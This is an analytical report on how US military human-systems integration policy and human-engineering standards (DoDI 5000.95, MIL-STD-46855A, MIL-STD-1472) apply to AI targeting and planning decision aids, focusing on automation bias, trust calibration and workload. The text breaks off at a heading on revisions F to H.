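# Human-systems integration and military human-factors standards for AI decision aids

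## AI decision aids, human judgment and human-systems integration

A military AI decision aid is software that provides information, ranks options or recommends actions to a person who makes the decision. It may mark a vehicle on a satellite image as a probable rocket launcher, sort possible targets by priority, or draft courses of action for a commander to choose among. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself is not a decision aid, although the two can share components. Because a person makes the decision, an aid's value depends on how that person uses its output.

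Armed forces have worked since the Second World War on fitting equipment to the people who operate it. In the United States, this work is part of human-systems integration (HSI), the acquisition discipline that plans for the people who will operate, maintain and support a system. HSI design standards are detailed, and a contract can make them binding on a supplier. Governments' principles for military AI are much more general and tend to call for "appropriate" human judgment without explaining what would count as appropriate. It is an open question whether HSI standards could help define it.

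Under an executive order of 5 September 2025, the Department of Defense uses "Department of War" as a secondary designation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. This report uses "Department of Defense", which is still the statutory name, for the institution, and "Department of War" where a document was issued under that name.

### What decision aids do

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video using computer vision. The system combines satellite imagery, drone video and other intelligence on one map, where detection algorithms mark what they classify as vehicles, launchers or buildings. Staff can open a detection, compare it with other sources, nominate it as a target and pass it along a digital workflow. The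 software can also suggest which available unit or weapon might strike it. NATO's operational command acquired a version in 2025.

Planning officers can use staff tools built on large language models to summarise a week of intelligence reports, draft an order, or propose courses of action with the advantages and drawbacks of each. These tools' errors are harder to see than those of image-detection tools. An officer can check a false detection against the original image, but a fluent summary may leave out a crucial report, and the officer can find the omission only by checking the reports.

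Figures on use are incomplete. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put Maven's active users at more than 20,000 in May 2025. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) counts more than 300 AI projects under way in the department, not all of them decision aids. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January would give all three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial models through a portal called GenAI.mil, but the number who use it for operational decisions is unknown. Another project in the strategy, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

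### Trust, reliance and workload

Suppose an AI decision aid at a division headquarters marks a truck at the edge of a town as a mobile rocket launcher, with 87 per cent confidence, and recommends a strike by an artillery unit within range. The officer on the night shift can accept the recommendation, reject it, or check it against earlier images and other reports. That choice is *reliance*. *Trust* is the officer's attitude to the aid, and it does not always match reliance. For example, an officer who distrusts the aid may still accept its advice because eleven more entries are waiting for review.

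*Trust calibration* is the match between how much a user trusts an aid and how reliable it is in the case at hand. For example, an aid might identify launchers correctly 90% of the time in open country by day, but only 60% of the time among buildings at night. An officer who trusts it equally in both settings is miscalibrated in at least one of them, even if that level of trust matches the aid's overall accuracy.

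*Automation bias* is over-reliance on an automated aid instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two types of error. In a *commission error*, the officer acts on wrong advice. For example, the officer approves a strike on a truck that the aid marked as a launcher, but the truck was a crane, and nobody opened the earlier images that showed it on a building site. In an *omission error*, the officer fails to act because the aid gave no alert. For example, the aid does not mark a real launcher elsewhere in the same image, and the officer does not look for it. A bad outcome does not by itself prove automation bias. If the officer checked every available source and they all pointed to a launcher, then approving the strike was a mistake, but not one caused by over-reliance on the aid.

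*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, rejecting an algorithm's advice that should have been accepted. After the aid's error with the crane last week, the officer may dismiss tonight's correct detection. *Workload* is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity. The officer may have time to check each entry at twelve an hour, but probably not at sixty. An aid can relieve the officer of searching images but add the job of checking detections, so it does not necessarily lower overall workload.

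### The human-judgment principles

The central American text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. Its main rule is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary has entries for "failure", "fielding" and "operating state", but none for "appropriate levels" or "human judgment". American diplomats have defended this vagueness at United Nations talks, arguing that the right level differs between weapons and situations. A ship's defence against a salvo of missiles does leave less room for deliberation than a strike planned over two days. But the directive needs to explain how the level varies with the situation, and it does not.

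The rule also does not require a human to approve every engagement, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further action by an operator. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank commentary on the 2012 version, pointed out that the policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop," and the 2023 version does not use it either.

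The directive's clauses on the human-machine interface come closest to human factors engineering, the part of HSI concerned with designing equipment and software to fit human abilities and limits. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by making clear which actions are theirs and which are the system's. It must also give transparent feedback on system status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A neighbouring clause calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain.

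A test team could examine each of these points if it had a threshold, but the directive sets none. It gives no task, error rate or time limit for judging whether an interface is "readily understandable". The clauses also mostly concern the state of the machine. The officer's screen could satisfy them by showing that every sensor is working and every button is labelled, without showing that detections among buildings at night are wrong four times in ten. The glossary does list "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of a failure, which gives testers a reason to look for over-reliance but no way to measure it.

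It is unclear how much of this applies to decision aids. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so on a plain reading it does not cover a language model that drafts courses of action. But its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that use autonomy to cue potential targets to operators or to rank selected targets, provided the operator still decides what to engage. It therefore covers a cueing aid built into a tank's fire control. Maven is a less clear case. It performs the same functions from a headquarters, separately from any single weapon, but the directive refers readers to the department's dictionary for the meaning of "weapon system", and that definition includes a weapon's "related equipment".

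CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the White House ordered a revision in June 2026, argues for treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right and changing definitions and regulation accordingly. This would bring tools like Maven much more clearly within the rules. That supporters of the proposal want new definitions suggests that the current ones don't settle whether such tools are covered. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers updating the existing definitions to replacing them.

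Before the department fields an autonomous weapon, three senior officials must normally verify that its interfaces, training and doctrine have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, so the cueing aid in the tank does not go through it, even though the human-judgment rule covers the aid. The armed services must still test these weapons and certify the training of their operators, but no other procedure requires senior officials to find that the rule has been satisfied.

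The department's AI ethical principles, which the Secretary of Defense adopted on 21 February 2020, apply more widely, to AI capabilities in general. The five principles are that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the responsible principle, personnel should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and under the traceable principle, they should have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology. The equitable principle covers unintended bias in the AI, which is separate from a user's bias towards accepting its output. Directive 3000.09 instructs two offices, those responsible for research and engineering and for digital and AI matters, to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice.

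That work has not reached every program. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. NPR reported that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, six tenets based on the ethical principles and set out in a 2021 memo. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the ten were a small sample of more than 300. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also stressed that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction.

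The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, mentions automation bias by name. It calls on states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments suited to the context and to mitigate the risk of automation bias. This clause covers decision aids whether or not they count as weapons. However, the declaration does not define automation bias or indicate how much is too much. The clause also relies on training alone, so a state could meet it with a lecture and no change to the decision aid's interface.

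NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. It calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and says that clear human responsibility shall apply. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares this wording with that of other countries. Britain's Ministry of Defence refers to "appropriate human oversight" and to meaningful human control, a term from arms-control debate for people keeping informed, effective influence over an AI system. Responsibility is the clearest of these ideas because a military can always name the officer who approved a strike, but this does not establish that the officer had the time or information to judge.

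### The AI strategy and the revision of Directive 3000.09

The January 2026 strategy does not address human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that the strategy had "apparently removed" the requirement in Directive 3000.09. The public text does not support this claim, since it neither mentions the directive nor repeals any part of it, but the strategy also has a classified annex.

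The strategy is more likely to affect human judgment indirectly. The Department of War ordered that all existing AI policy guidance be made consistent with the strategy, listed test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to fielding, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is departmental policy, so the board could in principle waive its requirements. The strategy also accepts "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

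Two further provisions of the strategy affect decision aids. The newest commercial models are to reach users within 30 days of public release, so an officer who has learned where one model fails may soon be working with another. Future funding is to depend mainly on measures of usage and mission impact, but a usage count rises whenever an officer accepts a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper for program managers, describes the strategy as a complete shift from principles to timelines.

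The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and required a review every year after that. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Commanders remain accountable for meeting obligations such as the protection of civil liberties. The memorandum does not use the words "human judgment". A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Secretary that he was concerned a rapid update might compress testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

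*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the news outlet NOTUS, reports that a defense official said the department ensures a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions and cited Directive 3000.09 in support. This may describe the department's practice accurately, but it misdescribes the directive, for the reason CSIS had given years earlier.

The 90 days ended in early September, but no revised directive had been found by early December 2026, and the January 2023 text remains the published policy. Congress may act first. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defense bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI that emphasises human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while urging the department to make the most of both technologies.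 The defense act for the previous fiscal year already requires a department-wide framework for assessing AI models. Courtney's summary of that requirement lists model performance, testing procedures, security and ethical principles, but not how well people perform with the models.

### Human-systems integration

HSI deals with human performance, and its oldest branch, human factors engineering, took shape during the Second World War. American bomber pilots kept retracting the landing gear after touchdown when they meant to raise the flaps. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist working for the Army Air Forces, noticed that the two controls looked alike and sat side by side, and proposed differently shaped knobs that pilots could tell apart by touch. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones analysed 460 accounts of "pilot error" in the use of aircraft controls and found that in about half of them the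 pilot had mistaken one control for another. Better training would have done little for these pilots, because they already knew what each control did. The finding is evidence against relying on training alone to address automation bias.

HSI extended this approach from the cockpit to the whole staffing of a system, beginning with MANPRINT, an Army program of the 1980s. The Department of War's official web page on the discipline, *Human Systems Integration*, lists seven domains: manpower (how many people a system needs), personnel (what abilities they must have), training, human factors engineering, habitability, force protection and survivability, and safety and occupational health. The aim is to get the best performance from people and equipment together at the lowest cost of ownership, and the domains trade off against one another. For the officer on the night shift, human factors engineering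 would determine what the screen shows about a doubtful detection, training would cover the conditions in which the aid tends to fail, and manpower would determine how many entries one person has to judge in an hour. DoDI 5000.95 requires programs to plan for all this and, unlike Directive 3000.09, applies whether or not the system is a weapon.

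## What US human-systems integration policy requires of a program

The Department of Defense (DoD) issued Instruction 5000.95, on human-systems integration (HSI), on 1 April 2022. It replaced an enclosure in an older, general acquisition instruction, and DoD's *HSI Body of Knowledge* (2022) lists it beside separate instructions on engineering, testing and cost. It assigns its main duties to the capability developer, who defines what a service needs, and the program manager, who runs the purchase.

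DoD's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022), issued a month later as advice for program staff, repeats three of these duties. The developer or manager must plan an HSI program and run it from the first statement of user needs until the system's disposal. They must weigh the seven domains against one another, using data on human performance. They must also make sure HSI specialists take part in the working groups that write and review the program's documents. The statutory basis for these requirements is section 902 of Public Law 116-92, which DoD quotes in a briefing. It requires the Secretary of Defense to coordinate and manage HSI activities across the department's acquisition programs.

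These are duties to plan, analyse and consult. None of the three sets a level of human performance the system must reach, so any such level has to come from the program's own requirements documents. Without one, a manager buying the launcher-detection aid could carry out all three duties and still deliver a tool whose users approve every detection without looking.

The instruction still appears to be in force. *HSI Standards for Optimizing the Human in DoW Acquisition*, a talk by DeLuca, the department's director of specialty engineering, treats it as current. The talk was given after the department adopted the name Department of War, and the department's HSI web page also cites the instruction. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* runs to April 2026 and shows no replacement, but this is weak evidence because the log never recorded the 2022 instruction. The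 log does show that in January 2026 the department replaced the requirements process for which the guidebook was written.

### The HSI plan and the guidebook

According to DoD's guidebook, the program manager should have an HSI plan in place before engineering and manufacturing development, the stage at which a contractor turns a concept into a detailed design. The plan identifies risks to human performance, estimates their possible effects on cost and schedule, and explains how the program will reduce the risks. Two of the guidebook's examples fit decision aids well, although neither concerns AI. The first is skill decay. An officer who no longer searches images may get worse at it, but will still need the skill when the aid misses a launcher. The second is a design that depends on new software to cut staff, for which the manager should keep alternatives ready in case the software does not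 work as well as expected.

The program manager makes the decisions, with analysis and advice from HSI practitioners. In 2022, few managers had much preparation for this role. The Defense Acquisition University's introductory HSI course took two hours, and no acquisition career field required it.

DoD's engineering instruction, DoDI 5000.88 (DoD, 2020), also calls for frequent and repeated validation of features and usability with end users under defined operational conditions. For the launcher aid, that should mean officers working through a realistic queue at night, rather than a demonstration by the supplier's engineers.

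The guidebook says little about automation. Its manpower advice recommends automation to reduce operators' and maintainers' tasks, along with materials-handling machines and simulators that reduce the need for instructors. DoD lists nine design concerns under human factors engineering. The first, the allocation of functions between people and machines, mentions automation, and another includes "decision support systems" with memory aids and mental models. The guidebook does not mention artificial intelligence, trust, automation bias or human judgment.

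The policy uses "workload" in two senses. The glossary defines workload as a quantity of tasks, usually measured in standard hours of work, which is the figure a manpower planner needs. Its separate entry for workload analysis concerns whether people can perform reliably within their visual, physical, cognitive and physiological limits. Managers are to pursue designs that reduce workload and not trade them away for lesser priorities. But an AI aid can reduce the hours of work while making it harder for people to perform reliably. For example, it can remove hours of image search from the manpower estimate but leave the remaining officer to spend the whole shift judging doubtful detections.

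Cognitive requirements are also cruder than physical ones. The guidebook's model requirement for physical fit, taken from the design standard MIL-STD-1472, covers the central 90 per cent of male users and the central 90 per cent of female users, clothed and equipped for the task. Programs typically express cognitive requirements as response times, to prevent overload. Response time is a risky measure for a decision aid. Suppose the specification gave the officer 60 seconds to respond to each detection. Accepting the recommendation takes two seconds and opening the earlier images takes minutes, so an officer who never checked anything would easily meet the requirement.

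The passage closest to the human-judgment principle concerns "human-in-the-loop" requirements. DoD wants a program's capability documents to specify whether the program has any, and gives "human in control", "manual override" and "completely autonomous operations" as examples. A decision aid meets a "human in control" requirement by definition, no matter how little the officer knows about the detection on the screen.

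The services add their own rules to these, such as Army Regulation 602-2, and have their own formats for training plans. An aid that both the Army and the Marine Corps used would appear in two different plans, and its users might learn different things about where it fails.

### Functions, tasks and decision support in MIL-STD-46855A

DoD's *MIL-STD-46855A*, the process standard for human engineering (DoD's term for human factors engineering), sets out much of the contractor's share of the work. MIL-STD-1472 sets criteria for the finished equipment, whereas MIL-STD-46855A covers the analysis, design work and testing that lead up to it. GlobalSpec's *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* (2011), a catalogue entry, lists the 28-page version of 24 May 2011 as active. In the foreword, DoD calls the standard the primary document the services use to specify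 human engineering work and concedes "a lack of detail", which results from covering everything from small items to major systems. The buyer makes the standard binding by citing it in the contract's statement of work, and may cite all of it or only selected parts.

Under MIL-STD-46855A, the contractor starts by listing the functions the system must perform, then works out how best to divide them among people, hardware and software. For the launcher aid, the software would search the images and rank what it found, and the officer would decide whether to nominate a target. Either could compare a detection with earlier images. The comparison takes seconds if the software fetches those images and puts them beside the detection, but it may not happen at all if the officer has to find them. The contractor documents the allocation, which the buyer can order as a Human Engineering System Analysis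 Report.

The same part of the standard has a binding clause that bears directly on AI. DoD writes that designs "shall provide adequate decision support" to minimise situations in which people decide under uncertainty, time stress or workload stress, as happens on the night shift. The clause rests on the assumption that decision support relieves those conditions. A supplier could argue that the launcher aid is the decision support, so installing it satisfies the clause. Yet a label reading "87 per cent" can make an officer feel less uncertain without making the detection any more likely to be right, and a faster supply of detections adds to the time stress. The clause gives no test for "adequate", so a tester who disagreed with the supplier would have little basis for objecting. The same difficulty arises with "appropriate" levels of judgment.

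The contractor then analyzes the tasks, comparing how long each one takes with the time available and considering which tasks overlap, how accurate they must be and how performance holds up over sustained operations. If checking one detection takes four minutes, twelve entries an hour would occupy the officer for 48 minutes, which is just about feasible. Sixty entries an hour would take 240 minutes of checking, which would require five officers at 48 minutes each. A program that did this calculation early would know it had to provide more people, send them fewer entries or make each check much faster.

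Critical tasks need closer study. DoD's guidebook defines a task as critical if failing to perform it as the system requires will probably harm cost, reliability, efficiency, effectiveness or safety. Approving a target nomination clearly qualifies. MIL-STD-46855A lists 23 things to identify for each critical task, from workspace and tools to hazards. The table gives the entries that matter most for the launcher aid, with illustrative answers.

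| Item to identify | Possible entry for the launcher aid |
|---|---|
| Information required | Earlier images of the site, other reports, the aid's accuracy among buildings at night |
| Information available | The marked image, the label "launcher", a confidence of 87 per cent |
| Possible decisions | Accept, reject or check further |
| Time available | One minute, at sixty entries an hour |
| Feedback on the action taken | None before a report on the strike comes back |
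| Probability and severity of human error | The chance of approving a false detection, and the civilian deaths that could follow |
| Potential for error recovery | Good until the artillery fires, then none |
| Concurrent tasks | Radio traffic and the rest of the queue |

According to the first two rows, the officer needs to know how accurate the aid is in these conditions, but the screen does not show it. This gap is a cause of miscalibrated trust, a term the standard's list does not use. The contractor finds the gap only by treating the aid's accuracy as information the officer requires, which the list does not call for. An analyst who thought of the aid as one more sensor might enter "type and location of target" in both rows and see no problem.

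The row on human error requires a number. DoD's clause on allocating functions says only that human-error analysis "may provide useful information", but MIL-STD-46855A requires critical-task analysis to cover the probability and severity of error. The guidebook describes human reliability analysis, a method for estimating how likely a person is to make an error on a given task. Its list of error types includes omission and commission but doesn't define them. Reliability analysts usually use these terms to mean a skipped step and a step done wrongly, so a program could fill in both categories without asking whether the aid had caused the error.

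The number also depends on which detections the analyst counts. If the aid reports 60 vehicles among buildings in one night, 24 of them falsely, and the officer approves six of the false detections, the officer has wrongly approved 10 per cent of all detections but 25 per cent of the false ones. Only the second figure measures how well the officer catches the aid's mistakes.

The analysis is harder for a planning aid that summarises intelligence reports. The language model reads the reports, and the planning officer judges the summary. The officer needs to know if the summary left out a crucial report, but reading every report would take the time the tool was meant to save. The contractor would therefore have to design a partial check. Links from each sentence to its source would help the officer catch invented or distorted claims, but not omissions. A list of the reports the summary did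 not use would do more to reveal those.

DoD also requires workload analyses for individuals and teams, broken down into visual, auditory, motor and cognitive components. These would show whether the launcher aid had reduced the officer's overall effort. The analyses must look for underload as well as overload. Underload is a risk with a fairly reliable aid, because an officer who has just seen forty correct detections in a row has little to do and may stop looking.

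Under MIL-STD-46855A, when the analyses show a mismatch between the interface and its users, the contractor must change the design or restructure the tasks. The clause does not offer training as a remedy, so on paper the standard is stricter than the Political Declaration, whose clause on automation bias relies on training alone.

The contractor must also keep the task analyses up to date with the design. This is routine for most equipment, but with the rapid model updates that the January 2026 AI strategy calls for, the entry for the aid's accuracy at night could be out of date within weeks. To follow the clause faithfully, a program would have to remeasure that accuracy every time the model changes.

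### Experiments and tests with users

These duties apply to AI aids even when they are software or bought off the shelf. MIL-STD-46855A counts automated functions that need human monitoring or intervention as part of the human-system interface, and DoD holds commercial products to the same human engineering requirements as custom-built ones. If the contract cites those clauses, a supplier that builds a planning tool on a commercial language model has to study how officers use the tool.

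During design, the contractor must run experiments with representative users in a real or realistically simulated setting, starting as early as possible and repeating them as the design matures. DoD allows the results to change the original allocation of functions. For example, if officers in a simulation approved detections without opening the earlier images, the contractor could have the software display those images automatically and repeat the experiment.

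DoD requires the later tests to include the mission or a simulation of it, the critical tasks, participants who represent the range of intended users, performance data from operational or simulated conditions, and criteria for acceptable performance. Tests of the launcher aid would record how trained officers handled a queue of detections, how long they took and what they got wrong, and compare the results with the performance the program had required.

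Every failure during testing then goes to a human engineering review, which separates equipment failures from human error and from incompatibilities between the system and its users. The strike on the crane would be hard to classify, because the software misread the image and the officer accepted the misreading. When a human error occurs in a critical task, the standard also requires the contractor to find out why, identify any design features that contributed substantially, and propose a correction.

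A test can reveal such errors only if its queue includes false detections. DoD's list of test contents does not include wrong advice from an automated aid. If every detection in the test were correct, an officer who approved them all without reading them would get a perfect score. The final system test must include tasks in emergency and degraded modes, but an aid that marks a crane as a launcher with high confidence is not in a degraded mode, and its status lights may all be green. The test plan therefore has to include false detections, but the standard does not specify who should add them.

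Human engineering specialists have limited power over the design. MIL-STD-46855A provides that a qualified practitioner "shall" carry out the human engineering program, but only that the responsible practitioner "should" have sign-off authority over parts of the design, "as appropriate".

### Work on AI since 2022

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), published by the National Academies in the same year as the instruction, reviewed the state of the art and the research still needed. One chapter covered HSI processes and ways to measure how well people and AI systems collaborate and perform. It acknowledged that HSI standards and HSI policies for defense acquisition already existed. The department's later documents suggest that the measures were less developed than the processes.

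Some of the work since then has produced better process documents. The standards body SAE (2023) revised SAE6906A, which sets out what contractors should do across all of HSI, in numbered "shall" statements that a buyer can select for a particular contract. It also includes advice on adapting them to the department's acquisition pathways, one of which is for software. In 2022 the guidebook described such guidance only as forthcoming.

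In August 2025 the department announced that it had adopted a standard for human readiness levels, a counterpart to the technology readiness levels that track a new technology from basic research to completion. DoD (2025) quotes DeLuca as saying that the department had previously been unable to quantify the maturity of human-systems integration in its programs, which he called "a critical gap". The new scale should make it harder for a program to present a technically finished aid as ready when nobody has tried it with users. However, the scale measures progress, and a program would still need separate evidence on how often officers accept bad advice.

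Short, Cady and colleagues report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. An Army laboratory working with the center collected measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers in table-top exercises, simulations, force-on-force exercises and engineering events. The Department of War's HSI page lists machine learning and AI for "advanced teaming" among the technology development areas that the HSI community supports. This makes it a research goal but places no duty on a program manager.

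The department also issued a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems in February 2025 and another on autonomous systems that September. The second, DoD's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers machines that act more independently than a decision aid, but testing them also involves the problem of measuring people and software together. Its summary describes the available models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". It also warns that requirements for autonomous systems' behavior are often subjective, poorly defined or impossible to test.

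## What MIL-STD-1472 and similar design standards say about automation

The criteria in MIL-STD-1472, the Department of Defense's design standard, range from the size of letters on a screen to the delay before a keystroke registers. The current version appears to be revision H, dated 15 September 2020. The standards retailer Intertek Inform lists it as current in its catalogue entry *Human Engineering* (2020), and EverySpec, an online library of military standards, lists no later revision. However, EverySpec's page for the amended revision G, which the Department of Defense (2019) issued in January 2019, still labels that version "Active". Someone drafting a contract from that page could cite the wrong revision.

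Users work with a decision aid through a screen, and revision H covers screens and software in section 5.17, "Information systems". Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) reproduces that section clause by clause. Astro is a library of interface components for space applications, and its developers audited version 7 against the standard. Clause 5.17.23, "Automated system displays", only refers readers to 5.12.3, which the audit doesn't cover. Another clause points to 5.12 for "remotely handled automated systems", a phrase that suggests robots and uncrewed vehicles more than software that ranks targets. Section 5.12.3 may still contain automation requirements that 5.17 lacks.

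A contractor must follow provisions in the department's standards that use "shall" but can decline to follow those that use "should" or "may."

### What the standard measures well

Many clauses in 5.17 set numerical limits. Letters and symbols shall subtend at least 2.9 milliradians (10 minutes of arc) at the greatest expected viewing distance, and should subtend 4.5. For an officer sitting 70 centimetres from the screen, characters must therefore be at least 2 millimetres high, and preferably 3. A value that the user must read reliably shall not change more than once a second. A display shall use no more than 11 colours to distinguish categories of information.

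A separate table sets response times and is binding for critical systems such as fire control and command and control. A mouse click must produce a response within 0.1 seconds, and an error message must appear within 0.2 seconds. A simple inquiry may take up to two seconds, and a complex one up to ten. If the computer needs more than one second, it must show that it is working, and after ten seconds it must show progress.

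Testers can check any of these points with a ruler and a stopwatch, and two testers would get the same answer. The supplier also knows before building the product what would count as a failure. Directive 3000.09's call for a "readily understandable" interface has neither advantage. Numerical limits are suited to preventing simple slips like the cockpit errors that Fitts and Jones studied.

In the audit, Astro UXDS failed clauses on tooltips, keyboard shortcuts and colour contrast. The audit lists the response-time limits as "Not Applicable", since a component library cannot control how fast an application runs, and assigns responsibility for many such items to the application's developer. A supplier who built the launcher aid entirely from compliant components would therefore still have to test the finished product.

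### The clauses that affect decision aids

Section 5.17 has no clause on trust in automation or on confidence scores. The only recommendation it describes is a suggested correction for a misspelled command. Two clauses mention "workload". Several other clauses would affect how an officer used the launcher aid, and the table sorts the most relevant ones by the problem each relates to most closely. This sorting is an interpretation, because the standard groups its clauses by interface feature.

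| Problem | Clause in revision H | What it demands | Wording | Limitation for the launcher aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust calibration | 5.17.9.1 Feedback | Status information, and confirmation of the user's input | shall | Confirms the click, not the detection |
| Trust calibration | 5.17.9.2 System status | Access to information on operating modes and availability | shall | Shows that the aid is running, not how often it is right |
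| Trust calibration | 5.17.12.4 Built-in help | Help that covers system capabilities, among other things | shall | Does not mention known weaknesses |
| Trust calibration | 5.17.14.1.2 Precision | No more precision than the action or decision requires | shall | Could rule out "87 per cent" if the figure is spuriously exact |
| Trust calibration | 5.17.21.1.13 Display accuracy | The current display accuracy, "if applicable" | shall | Probably means accuracy of position |
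| Trust calibration | 5.17.7.1.3 Speech recognition | Use where errors matter little and are easy to correct | should | Covers speech only |
| Automation bias | 5.17.1.3 Human performance | An interface that minimises conditions contributing to human error | should | Not binding |
| Automation bias | 5.17.14.1.3 Context | Contextual information with each data display | shall | Leaves open which context |
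| Automation bias | 5.17.15.8.1 Grouping | All displays needed for an activity, grouped together | shall | Depends on how the program defines the activity |
| Automation bias | 5.17.20.2.3 Accepting defaults | Acceptance of a default value with one keystroke | shall | Makes accepting easier than checking |
| Automation bias | 5.17.20.2.4 Replacing defaults | A way to replace any default value | shall | Allows an override but does not prompt one |
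| Automation bias | 5.17.10.6 Critical entries | Acknowledgement before an irreversible or destructive entry takes effect | shall | An officer can acknowledge without checking |
| Automation bias | 5.17.10.10 Error recovery | A way to stop a process and return to earlier steps | shall | No use once the artillery has fired |
| Automation bias | 5.17.21.1.9 Highlighting | Distinctive marking of critical or abnormal data | shall | Draws attention away from launchers the aid missed |
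| Automation bias | 5.17.7.2.10.2 Alarm status | Alarm information when responsibility passes to another user | shall | Covers alarms, not last week's false detections |
| Workload | 5.17.1.2 Compatibility | Interfaces compatible with people's work and cognitive processes | shall | Sets no threshold |
| Workload | 5.17.4.2 User pacing | Data entry at the user's pace | shall | Does not limit how fast detections arrive |
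| Workload | 5.17.7.2.2 Communication | More than text chat for critical information if high workload is likely | shall | Concerns messages between people |
| Workload | 5.17.9.6 Task time | Time-sensitive actions no slower than on the predecessor system | shall | May count against time spent checking |
| Workload | 5.17.20.2.1 Use of defaults | Default values where feasible, to reduce workload | shall | Saves keystrokes, not thought |

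The speech-recognition clause is the most instructive because it covers software that can misinterpret its input. It advises designers to use speech recognition when the consequences of recognition errors are low, when errors would be easy to identify and correct, when designers expect infrequent use, and when the user can turn it off and enter data another way. Finding launchers in satellite images is also a recognition task. The launcher aid would fail the first condition, because an error could kill civilians, and would meet the second only if the officer had the earlier images available. These conditions are a sensible way to think about fallible recognition, but the standard applies them only to speech and only as advice.

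The clause on display accuracy comes closest to a binding requirement for reliability information. It appears alongside clauses on map scales and reading values from a graph, so it probably concerns how precisely a symbol marks a position. A buyer who wanted the screen to show how often the aid is right in current conditions could not safely rely on this clause, because a supplier would answer that the launcher symbol was within five metres of the truck.

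The clauses on context and grouping are more promising. The grouping clause would require the software to display the earlier images with a detection, but only if the program's task analysis listed them as information the officer needs to judge that detection.

Some binding clauses could make over-reliance worse. Suppose the aid fills in "rocket launcher" on the target nomination form. That entry is a default value, and revision H requires the software to let the officer accept it with one keystroke. The software must also let the officer replace it, but to do so the officer has to decide what the object is instead. The rule makes sense for a date or a unit of measurement, where a wrong default is usually obvious.

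The clause on task time has a similar effect. Suppose an officer can nominate a target in 20 seconds with the first version of the aid, but needs 90 seconds with the second because it opens the earlier images first. The supplier of the second version could be in breach for adding the check. Its best defence would be that the clause compares the time taken to complete an action "accurately", and that an officer who approves a strike on a crane in 20 seconds has not completed the action accurately.

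### How a wrong recommendation passes

On the night the aid marked a crane as a rocket launcher, the label was 3 millimetres high and in a standard font. It was red, as revision H requires for information that calls for a response. The image loaded in under two seconds, and the status panel correctly showed that the sensors and the network were working. When the officer clicked "approve", the software responded within a tenth of a second and required confirmation because the action was irreversible. The officer confirmed. All of these features complied with the standard and would have looked the same if the object had been a launcher.

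The criteria cover how the software presents information and handles what the user enters. None of them addresses whether the displayed information matches reality. The section on error management requires software to check the user's entries for validity, sequence, completeness and range, and to describe any error in a constructive and neutral tone, but Section 5.17 has no matching requirement that the user be able to check the software's conclusions. The 0.2-second limit for error messages starts when the system detects an error, so it did not apply that night, because the system detected none.

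Planning tools built on language models meet the standard even more easily. Revision H calls for language that suits the user's training and is as specific as possible to their application. Language models are good at producing such text, whether or not it is correct. For example, a summary can be clear, specific and free of non-standard abbreviations but omit the only report that a bridge is down.

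The accuracy of a detection algorithm belongs in its own performance specification, not in a display standard. But a specification that requires 90 per cent accuracy still allows one detection in ten to be wrong, and the officer has to identify the errors from the screen. A design standard could reasonably cover how the display helps the officer do that.

A tester might cite the broader clauses, which require displayed information to be clear enough for the user to perform the intended mission and interfaces to be compatible with users' cognitive processes. If officers approved a quarter of the false detections they saw, the tester could argue that the display violated both clauses. The supplier would point out that neither clause mentions a rate and argue that the display was clear.

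### From revision F to revision H

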